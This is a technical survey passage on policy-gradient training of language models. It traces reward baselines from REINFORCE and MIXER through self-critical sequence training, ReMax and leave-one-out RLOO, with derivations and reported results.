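# From Self-Critical Sequence Training to GRPO: Policy Gradients with Self-Made Baselines in Language Model Training

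## Background: training a text generator on a score for its whole output

Policy-gradient training teaches a language model using a score for its finished output. A formula, a program or another network scores each complete text the model generates, and the training step then makes that text more or less probable depending on the score. Researchers in image captioning and machine translation began using the method around 2015, with automatic scores that measure overlap with human-written references. Developers of large language models now use it with scores from networks that predict human judgements or from programs that check answers.

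The score of one sampled text is a noisy training signal, so almost every version of the method subtracts a baseline from it, which is an estimate of the expected score. Early work on text generation used a small learned predictor to estimate the baseline. Self-critical sequence training, a captioning method from 2016, instead used the captioning model's own output, and ReMax, RLOO and GRPO, algorithms for large language models from 2023 and 2024, do something similar. This line of work began with two complaints about how text generators were ordinarily trained.

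### Next-token training and the complaints against it

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$, which may be a question, a German sentence or an image, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the pick is a special end token. The pick can be random, in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), or it can always be the most probable token (greedy decoding). The probability of a complete response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

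$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called the policy. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable response, because a less likely token at one step can lead to a much more likely response overall. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping the $k$ most probable partial responses at each step, which takes about $k$ times as much computation.

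Ordinary training needs a human-written response $y^*$ for each prompt and minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of each of its tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The loss is stable and takes little compute. Every token of the reference supplies its own error signal, and the gradient follows by ordinary backpropagation. But during training the model predicts each token from $y^*_{<t}$, a prefix that a person wrote, while in use it predicts from a prefix it generated itself. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this discrepancy exposure bias. After one odd word, the context no longer resembles the training data, so the next prediction is less reliable and errors can accumulate through the sentence.

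An earlier remedy, scheduled sampling, replaces more and more of the human-written tokens in the input with the model's own predictions as training goes on. The target at each position, however, still comes from the reference text. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference reads "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The next target is still "walk", so the model learns to write the word twice.

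The harm from exposure bias is less certain than its frequent mention suggests. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, cite a recent analysis of imitation learning in which neither the guarantees nor the measured performance got worse as sequences grew longer. The guarantees assume that training minimizes the loss exactly, which nobody achieves with a neural network, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of the effect of the remaining error.

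The other complaint is that the training loss doesn't match the scores used for evaluation. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the reference's tokens, so a good paraphrase earns no credit. Researchers judged their systems by scores for whole outputs, which have no usable gradient. A tiny change in the weights shifts the token probabilities smoothly, but the greedily decoded text either stays the same or jumps to a different text, and its score jumps with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Keneshloo, Shi and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the period, names exposure bias and this mismatch as the two problems that reinforcement learning was meant to solve.

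### BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr

The scores are fixed metrics that compare a text with one or more human references. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced BLEU for machine translation. It is based on precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in a reference, and it credits each n-gram at most as often as it appears in any single reference. Against the reference "a dog runs", the candidate "a dog a dog" therefore gets two of its four words credited. The final score is the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words, times a brevity penalty of $e^{1 - l_S/l_C}$ when the candidate length $l_C$ is less than the reference length $l_S$. A candidate half as long as its reference keeps 37% of its score. BLEU is awkward for single sentences because the geometric mean is zero if a sentence has no matching four-word run. Chen,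 Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, recommend it for comparing whole corpora but call it poor at comparing individual sentences, which a training reward has to do.

ROUGE leans toward recall. Its measures count the units that a machine summary shares with human summaries (*ROUGE*, 2004). ROUGE-2 is the share of two-word sequences in the human summaries that also appear in the machine summary. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines the precision and recall of that sequence into one number.

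*CIDEr* (2014) introduced a metric designed for image captioning. It weights each n-gram by how often it occurs in a caption and how rare it is across the captions of all images, so "on a" gets very little weight and "giraffe" gets a lot. The score is the cosine similarity between the weighted n-gram counts of the candidate and those of each reference, averaged over the references and over n-gram lengths from one to four words. The version in general use, CIDEr-D, also limits the credit for repeated words and penalizes captions whose length differs from the reference, because some sentences that people judged poor had scored well under the original formula.

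All three metrics undervalue good text that is worded differently from the reference texts. Chen and colleagues scored one human caption for each test image against five other human captions of the same image. These captions scored only 0.217 out of 1 on BLEU with runs of up to four words.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

A metric without a gradient can still guide training, provided that the gradient goes through the policy's probabilities and leaves the metric alone. Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The goal is a high average reward over the responses that the policy samples:

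$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights. Since the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

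The sum has too many terms to evaluate, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ responses of twenty words. But the last expression is an average over the policy's own samples, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. We generate a response, compute its reward, and multiply the reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability. That log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the same reward multiplies every token's term. Williams (1992) introduced this family of estimators under the name REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

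REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average but can be far off in any one instance. Suppose the policy samples four responses to a prompt, and they earn rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 1. Plain REINFORCE raises the probability of three of them, including the two mediocre ones, and does nothing about the worst. Adding 100 to every reward would leave the ranking unchanged, but the update would then try to raise the probability of all four with almost equal force. Subtracting 1 from each original reward gives weights of 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the update promotes the best response, demotes the worst and leaves the others alone.

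Subtracting such a number $b$, the baseline, leaves the expected gradient as it was. The term that it adds is $-b$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and that average is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 for any weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires only that $b$ not depend on the sampled response $y$, since otherwise $b$ could not be factored out of the sum. It may depend on the prompt, on a second network's prediction from the prompt, or on other responses sampled independently. The difference $r(x,y) - b$ is called the advantage of the response.

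An example with two possible responses shows the effect of the subtraction. Suppose response A earns a reward of 2 and response B earns 1, and a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of A to $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1 - p$ for A and $-p$ for B. At $p = 0.5$, the true gradient of the expected reward is $p(1-p) = 0.25$, and the one-sample estimates are as follows.

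| Baseline | Estimate if A comes up | Estimate if B comes up | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 3.06 |

The mean of the gradient estimate is the same for every baseline, but the variance in the table equals $0.25\,(b - 1.5)^2$. With a baseline of 1.5, either sample gives the exact gradient, while with a baseline of 5 the estimates are much noisier than with no baseline. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in general the variance under any baseline is the lowest attainable variance plus a weighted squared distance from the best baseline.

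The policy's average reward is the best constant baseline at $p = 0.5$, but not in general. The best constant weights each reward by the squared length of the response's log-probability gradient, and rare responses have long gradients. If A has probability 0.9, the average reward is 1.9 while the best baseline is 1.1. Using 1.9 still cuts the variance from 0.109 to 0.058. The average reward is usually a decent choice and is much easier to estimate, so most practical methods approximate it.

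### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook AI Research applied REINFORCE to text generation with recurrent networks, then the standard architecture. When they started from random weights, the policy almost never produced a sentence with a useful score, and they could not get training to converge in reasonable time. Their solution, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), starts from a model that has already learned to write passable text through cross-entropy training. In their illustration, such a model effectively chooses among about 50 words at each step, compared with about 10,000 for a model with random weights.

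The network first trains with cross-entropy alone for 20 to 25 passes over the data. For the next five passes, cross-entropy covers all but the last two or three words of each sentence, and the network samples those last words itself and learns from them by REINFORCE. The sampled part then grows by another two or three words every five passes until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence. The reward, which arrives only at the end of the sentence, was BLEU for translation and captioning and ROUGE-2 for summarization. The baseline was a linear regression that predicted the final reward from the network's internal state at each word, and the regression's error did not flow back into the network.

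The test scores below are for greedy decoding. The summarization task was to write headlines for news articles, and the translation task was to translate German subtitles into English.

| Task (metric) | Cross-entropy | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

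MIXER scores highest on all three tasks, 1 to 3 points above cross-entropy. On two of them, its greedy output also beat the other methods with beam search, while using much less computation to decode. The middle column helps separate the two complaints, because scheduled sampling exposes the model to its own words but keeps the word-level loss. In translation, scheduled sampling achieves about four fifths of MIXER's gain, so most of the improvement there may have little to do with the metric. In summarization, it lowers the score, and nearly all of MIXER's gain comes from training for the score itself.

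The same experiments also show that training for one score can lower another. On summarization, the MIXER model trained on ROUGE-2 reached a BLEU of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for plain cross-entropy and 9.32 for MIXER trained on BLEU. Better summaries should have raised both metrics, so at least some of the ROUGE-2 gain was specific to that metric's formula.

Ranzato and colleagues thought the baseline most needed improvement. They wrote that poor estimates of the average reward can slow convergence, and they hoped for better estimation methods.

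### Learning from human feedback

A fixed metric requires a reference text for every prompt and good answers that resemble one another. Translations and captions roughly meet both conditions, but a request for a story about a wise frog does not. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the fixed metric with a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used this method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers, using the usual cross-entropy loss. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and the researchers trained the reward model to give the preferred response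 the higher score. In the last stage, the policy wrote responses to 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model gave each complete response one score, which a reinforcement learning algorithm used to update the policy.

What the policy maximizes in that last stage is the score minus a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from the supervised model:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

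The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model, and $\beta$ controls how strong the penalty is. If the policy makes a response much more probable than the reference model does, the response loses part of its reward. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

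The algorithm was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. Generating responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. After the first step the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio $\rho_t$, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and it limits how far the ratio can profitably move:

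$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

$A_t$ is the advantage of the token at position $t$. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more probable than when the policy sampled it, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20% less probable. If an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the token still contributes to the gradient, which can reverse the change. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so PPO's gradient equals the REINFORCE gradient with the same advantages. The two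 gradients differ only when the training loop reuses its samples.

PPO computes its advantages using a critic, a second network that predicts the expected final reward from the prompt and the response so far. The critic serves the same purpose as MIXER's linear regression, but in language model training it is itself a large language model. Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs with the weights of their 6-billion-parameter reward model. Because the critic's prediction changes from token to token, PPO can in principle credit or blame particular words, even though the reward model scores only the whole response. The critic also adds memory and computation, since it has to be trained alongside the policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts four models in a PPO run: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the critic.

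Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. These results reflect the whole pipeline, including the human demonstrations. A comparison with the model that had only the supervised training is a fairer test of the reinforcement learning stage, and contractors preferred InstructGPT in 73% of those cases.

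MIXER's main parts all appear in this pipeline: the cross-entropy start, the samples from the model itself, the single score at the end of the response and the learned predictor that serves as a baseline. Lambert describes how several research groups have since returned to simpler REINFORCE-style algorithms without a critic, and how training on reasoning problems with automatically checked answers often drops the KL penalty too. These changes raise the questions of which parts of the older method current training needs, and whether the reasons that held for small captioning networks still hold for large pretrained models. BLEU and CIDEr are formulas that always return the same value for the same text and references, whereas a reward model is an estimate with errors that the policy can learn to exploit. This raises a further question, with no counterpart in the work on BLEU and CIDEr, about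 how such errors affect the baseline and what a rising score means.

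## The model's own greedy output as the baseline

MIXER's baseline was a regression that had to be trained to predict the reward while the policy kept changing. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret et al., 2016) replaced the regression with the score of the captioning network's own greedy output. For each image, the method (SCST) decodes a second caption greedily and subtracts its score from that of the sampled caption. *ReMax* (Li, Xu et al., 2023) applied the same formula to large language models, with a reward model in place of CIDEr.

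### Self-critical sequence training

For an image $x$, the network samples one caption, $y$, and decodes another, $\hat{y}$, greedily. CIDEr scores both against the human captions of the image, and the gradient estimate is

$$\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \hat{y})\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training makes a sampled caption more probable if it scores higher than the greedy caption and less probable if it scores lower. If the two captions are identical, nothing changes. The greedy caption contributes only its score, and no gradient flows through it.

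Take again the four sampled responses with rewards 2, 1, 0 and 1, and suppose that the greedy response earns 1.5.

| Reward | Weight without a baseline | Advantage over the average, 1 | Advantage over the greedy response, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

SCST draws one caption per image at each step, so the rows represent four possible draws. The greedy baseline lowers the probability of the two mediocre responses, which an average baseline leaves unchanged.

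The effect on individual words follows from the last layer of the network, where the softmax function turns a vector of raw scores, one for each word in the vocabulary, into probabilities. At position $t$, a training step moves these raw scores in the direction

$$\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \hat{y})\big)\,\big(\mathbf{1}_{y_t} - \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{y_t}$ is 1 for the sampled word and 0 for all others. Suppose the sampled word had probability 0.2 and another word had 0.5. With an advantage of 0.5, the sampled word's score moves by +0.4 and the other word's by −0.25, each times the learning rate. With an advantage of −0.5 the signs flip, so when a sample loses, the words that were already likely gain the most.

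A baseline need only be independent of the sampled response given the prompt, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) puts it. The greedy score meets this condition even though it depends on the network's weights, because greedy decoding always returns the same caption for a given image and weights, whatever the sampler draws. The baseline therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

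Rennie and colleagues chose the greedy score to reduce variance and to make training consistent with use. A learned baseline is inaccurate until it has been trained enough, and then it must be updated as the policy changes, while the greedy score always reflects the current weights and takes one extra decoding. Captioning systems also decoded greedily at test time, so a sample got a positive weight only if it scored higher than the caption the system would have produced. Rennie and colleagues wrote that this forces SCST to improve the model under its test-time decoder.

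That last claim, as stated, doesn't follow from the algebra. Since the baseline term averages to zero, the expected update is the same with a greedy baseline, a learned baseline or none. In all three cases, training increases the average reward of sampled captions, and any rise in the greedy caption's reward is a side effect. A greedy baseline can still affect a real training run, but only by changing the noise in updates estimated from finite samples.

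### The captioning experiments

Rennie and colleagues trained on Microsoft COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each, using 113,287 images for training and 5,000 for testing. Their networks joined a pretrained image recognizer to a small recurrent network with 512 hidden units. They first trained with cross-entropy and scheduled sampling, as in earlier work, and then switched to the reward. They chose CIDEr-D because training on it raised the other metrics too. On one of their simpler networks, it lifted BLEU from 28.6 to 31.9, while training on BLEU itself reached 33.2 but left CIDEr at 94.4, far below the 106.3 from training on CIDEr. (Published CIDEr scores are on a scale that goes well above 100.)

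That simpler network, which received the image as a single vector, scored 90.9 after cross-entropy training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 101.9 without a baseline, 104.9 with MIXER's learned baseline and 106.3 with the greedy baseline. These runs followed MIXER's schedule, which extends reinforcement learning over the sentence a few words at a time. Rennie and colleagues later found that training on COCO without the schedule was faster and gave equal or better results.

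The more careful comparison used a stronger network that could attend to different parts of the image, with four random seeds for each method and no gradual schedule. Plain REINFORCE averaged 110.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds. A learned baseline gave 113.2 ± 0.2 and SCST gave 113.8 ± 0.3. The network had started from about 98, so most of the improvement came from training on the reward, even without a baseline. A learned baseline added about 3 points, and using the greedy score instead added another 0.6. This last difference was significant in a t-test on every metric except ROUGE, but with a lenient threshold of 0.1 and only four seeds.

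An ensemble of four attention networks trained with SCST raised the best CIDEr score on the official COCO leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. The choice of baseline explains little of this gain. In tests on the researchers' own data split with greedy decoding, an ensemble of four such networks scored 102.0 after cross-entropy training, 113.8 with plain REINFORCE, 116.6 with a learned baseline and 116.8 with SCST.

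Measurements of the gradient's variance are consistent with this modest advantage. SCST had lower variance than the learned baseline over most of training, but much higher variance in the first epoch, when most sampled captions scored far below the greedy one. A network that has just finished cross-entropy training makes more mistakes when it samples than when it decodes greedily, so the greedy score is a poor estimate of the average sample's score. The gap between the two scores shrinks as training concentrates the policy's probability on fewer captions.

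The experiments don't show that the greedy baseline fits the network specifically to the greedy decoder used at test time. Beam search usually improves on greedy decoding, but it hardly did after SCST. If the greedy baseline were the reason, beam search should have helped more after training with the other methods. The CIDEr scores of one selected attention network per method show no such difference.

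| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 97.9 | 99.4 | 1.5 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 110.2 | 110.5 | 0.3 |
| REINFORCE with a learned baseline | 112.9 | 113.0 | 0.1 |
| SCST | 113.7 | 114.0 | 0.3 |

Training on sampled captions is enough to make the benefit of beam search nearly disappear, whichever baseline is used. Ranzato and colleagues had already seen this with MIXER. Of the two reasons for the greedy baseline, these results support only the one about variance, and even there the advantage over a learned baseline is small. The strongest practical argument for SCST was its simplicity, since it has no second predictor to design or tune. Rennie and colleagues also tried recomputing the baseline at every word, but this brought no significant further gain.

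SCST spread quickly. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) applied the greedy baseline to summarization, and the survey by Keneshloo and colleagues wrote the self-critical loss in a form that fits any text generator. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) describes the method as the new standard for training captioning models and lists other uses in video captioning, reading comprehension and speech recognition. By then, researchers had used the greedy baseline mostly on small networks trained for a single task.

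### ReMax

Li and colleagues came to the greedy baseline from the cost of PPO. They argued that a critic is of little use when generating a response is quick, appending a token has no random outcome and the only reward comes at the end. Their replacement for PPO goes through the following steps for each batch of prompts:

1. The policy samples a response $y$ to each prompt.
2. The policy generates a second response $\hat{y}$ greedily.
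3. The reward model scores both responses, and the algorithm subtracts the greedy response's score from the sample's.
4. The algorithm adds up the log-probabilities of the sampled response's tokens and multiplies the sum by the difference in scores.
5. It averages the products over the batch and takes one gradient step to increase that average.

These steps are SCST with a reward model in place of CIDEr. The main addition is a KL penalty, which Li and colleagues subtract from each token's weight. The penalty uses either that token's own log-ratio to the reference model or the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Both versions worked, but the summed version restrained the policy more strongly, so they cut its coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 to get comparable results.

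Neither Rennie nor SCST appears in the paper's text or reference list. Li and colleagues call the greedy baseline "a new variance-reduction technique" and trace it to general work on REINFORCE with baselines. They cite Ranzato and colleagues for earlier use of REINFORCE on text, remarking that such work was restricted to small networks, and they cite several papers on reinforcement learning for machine translation. The two methods share an estimator, but the paper doesn't show whether Li and colleagues knew of SCST or found the idea independently.

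ReMax showed that the estimator works with a learned reward on models hundreds of times larger than the captioning networks. Li and colleagues first compared it with plain REINFORCE on OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, using a public dataset of conversations with human preference labels. REINFORCE diverged, with the length of its gradient growing rapidly and the reward staying poor, while ReMax trained stably. On Llama-2-7B, REINFORCE no longer diverged, but its gradient length fluctuated and it ended with a lower reward than ReMax.

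Plain REINFORCE is a weak comparison here. In the OPT run, the average evaluation rewards were negative, between about −9 and −3, so without a baseline, training lowered the probability of nearly every sampled response, however good it was. A running average of past rewards would also have corrected this. The comparison shows that a policy of this size needs some baseline, but it provides little evidence about whether the greedy response is a better baseline than the alternatives.

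### What removing the critic saves

Li and colleagues calculate that ReMax needs about 46% less memory than PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model. Training a model of that size takes about 147 gigabytes for its weights, gradients, optimizer state and intermediate results, while a frozen model takes about 12.5. PPO uses two trained and two frozen models, which take 319 gigabytes in total. ReMax removes the critic, one of the trained models, and needs 172. This saving assumes a critic as large as the policy. The largest InstructGPT policy was almost 30 times the size of its critic, so removing the critic would have saved only a few percent.

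ReMax also trained faster. On four GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, one pass over 33,000 samples took it 1.8 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for PPO. Li and colleagues explain the difference with a simple estimate of the time per step:

$$\text{PPO: } t_{\text{gen}} + 2\,t_{\text{back}} \qquad\qquad \text{ReMax: } 2\,t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{back}}$$

Here $t_{\text{gen}}$ is the time to generate one response for every prompt in the batch, and $t_{\text{back}}$ is the time for the backward pass that trains one model. ReMax replaces a backward pass with an extra generation, so it saves time only if generation is faster.

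In the fastest ReMax run, the two generations took 9.2 seconds together and the backward pass took 4.0, for a total of 13.2 seconds per step. PPO needs one generation and two backward passes, so it would have taken about 12.6 seconds. PPO was slower in practice because it didn't fit on the GPUs and had to keep its optimizer state in the computer's main memory. When ReMax also kept its optimizer state there, it took 2.0 hours. ReMax was therefore faster largely because it used less memory, and its advantage should shrink or reverse where responses are long and memory is plentiful.

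ReMax at least matched PPO in output quality. Llama-2 models trained with the two methods reached the same average reward-model score, 5.13. With GPT-4 as the judge on 805 test questions, ReMax won 84% of comparisons against the supervised model, 64% against PPO, and 75% against direct preference optimization, which learns from human comparisons without a reward model. But its responses to the evaluation prompts averaged 178 tokens, compared with 132 for PPO. Li and colleagues attribute the extra length to bias in the preference data. AI judges often favor longer answers, so some of the margin over PPO may reflect length.

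A later experiment applied ReMax to Mistral-7B, a stronger model that had already been through supervised training. The resulting model won 94.78% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, a record for open models of that size at the time. This run used one seed and a larger, 13-billion-parameter reward model, so the score reflects much more than the choice of baseline.

### How far the greedy reward is from the average

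Li and colleagues prove that ReMax's gradient estimate is unbiased and that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, though that point may not be the best policy. The convergence proof relies only on the rewards and the baseline being bounded, so it would also work for a constant baseline within the same range.

Their result on variance does concern the greedy response, but in a very small world. It assumes two possible responses of one token each, with positive rewards $r_A > r_B$. Let $p$ be the probability of the better response, A. If $p$ is at most one half, the greedy baseline gives lower variance than no baseline. Above one half, where A is the greedy response, it does so only if

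$$p < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r_B}{2\,(r_A - r_B)}$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, the right-hand side is 1 and the condition always holds. With rewards of 2 and 0.5, the greedy baseline increases the variance once $p$ exceeds two thirds. Adding a large constant to both rewards makes the condition hold again, because it leaves ReMax's advantages unchanged but raises the variance of the version without a baseline. Li and colleagues prove a similar limit on $p$ when the baseline is the expected reward, $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{r_B}{3(r_A - r_B)}$, which is higher than the greedy baseline's limit whenever either is below 1.

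*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the expected reward is the best baseline only under certain conditions, such as when reward and gradient length are unrelated. Suppose this holds in the running example and the expected reward is 1. The excess variance is then proportional to the baseline's squared distance from 1, which is 1 without a baseline and 0.25 with the greedy baseline of 1.5. The greedy baseline therefore removes three quarters of the variance that a baseline could remove, even though it pushes down the probability of three of the four samples. It would increase the variance only if the greedy response earned more than twice the average reward.

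The mismatch is worse when answers are checked automatically. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes ReMax, along with GRPO and RLOO, as a method for training on such problems, where the reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The greedy baseline can then only be 1 or 0, so it in effect rounds the policy's success rate to one of those values. If the greedy answer is wrong, the baseline is 0 and ReMax is the same as plain REINFORCE on that prompt. If the greedy answer is right, only incorrect samples update the policy.

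If a problem has one right and one wrong answer, and the policy gives the right one with probability 0.6, the true gradient with the single weight from the earlier two-response example is 0.24. The estimates are as follows.

| Baseline | Estimate if the answer is right | Estimate if it is wrong | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Greedy response, 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.086 |
| Expected reward, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.010 |

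The greedy baseline more than doubles the variance here, while the expected reward cuts it to a quarter.

The extra noise may not matter much in a large training run, because big batches average much of it away. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives some evidence. It replaced GRPO's baseline, the average reward of several samples for the same prompt, with a constant 0 in some runs and a constant 1 in others, the two values the greedy baseline can take. Models trained with either constant solved about as many problems on the first try as models trained with the average. Other researchers had found the constant 1 better, but neither finding suggests that an off-center baseline ruins training. The noise could still do more harm in projects with small batches and short training budgets.

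### Sampled chat and the price of a second response

Captioning systems used greedy decoding, whereas chat models usually sample. Li and colleagues evaluated ReMax on AlpacaEval at a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens but still involves chance. Users then no longer see the greedy response, so Rennie and colleagues' argument about matching the test-time decoder, already weak for captions, doesn't apply.

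In one variant of ReMax, Li and colleagues saved time by stopping the greedy response at 128 tokens, half the usual limit, and scoring the unfinished text. Training reached comparable rewards in 1.4 hours instead of 1.8. A deployed model shouldn't stop halfway through its answers, but the score of a partial answer can still be a usable estimate of the expected reward. The estimate can't be arbitrarily crude, though, since performance fell markedly when the response was cut to 64 tokens.

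The proof that the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged also doesn't quite hold for the Llama-2 runs. The policy sampled only from the most probable tokens that together covered 90% of the probability, while the loss used log-probabilities from the full distribution. The average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over such samples isn't exactly zero, so the baseline shifts the expected gradient slightly.

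Greedily decoding a second caption of about ten words takes almost no compute. A chat or reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens per response, and ReMax uses up to half of its generation time on greedy responses that the policy never learns from directly. Another random sample would take about as much compute to generate, and it could both train the policy and help estimate the expected reward. Captioning research had already moved away from greedy baselines by 2020, when *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* reported better results without extra computation, using a different baseline made from the model's own captions.

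## Other samples for the same prompt as the baseline

If the policy samples several responses to each prompt, the baseline for each response can be the average reward of the others. Ruotian Luo used this baseline in image captioning in 2020, and researchers at Cohere applied it to large language models in 2024 under the name REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO).

### The leave-one-out baseline

Suppose the policy independently samples $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ to the prompt $x$, and they earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$. The baseline for response $i$ is the mean reward of the other $K-1$, and the gradient estimate is an average over the group:

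$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j \qquad\qquad \hat{g} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i - b_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The four responses of the running example then get the following advantages.

| Reward | Mean of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Reward minus the mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4/3 | −4/3 | −1 |
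| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This baseline is random, so the proof for a constant baseline needs one more step. The reward $r_j$ depends only on $y_j$, which the policy sampled independently of $y_i$. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so for any $j \neq i$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r_j\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[r_j]\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r_j] \cdot 0 = 0$$

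The baseline $b_i$ is the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because those samples are drawn independently of sample $i$. The argument fails if the samples depend on one another, for instance if the sampler avoids repeating earlier responses.

It also doesn't cover the mean of the whole group, $\bar{r}$, which includes the response's own reward. But $K\bar{r} = r_i + (K-1)\,b_i$, and therefore

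$$r_i - \bar{r} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

Using the full mean shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which is 3/4 in the last column of the table. The expected gradient keeps its direction, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates for its smaller size. The factor matters only if the loss contains another term with a fixed weight, such as a separate KL penalty, or if $K$ differs between prompts. GRPO subtracts the full mean and, in its original form, also divides by the group's standard deviation, which has other effects.

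A mean of a few samples is a noisy estimate of the expected reward. If the rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the response's own reward contributes $\sigma^2$ to the variance of its advantage and the mean of the others contributes $\sigma^2/(K-1)$:

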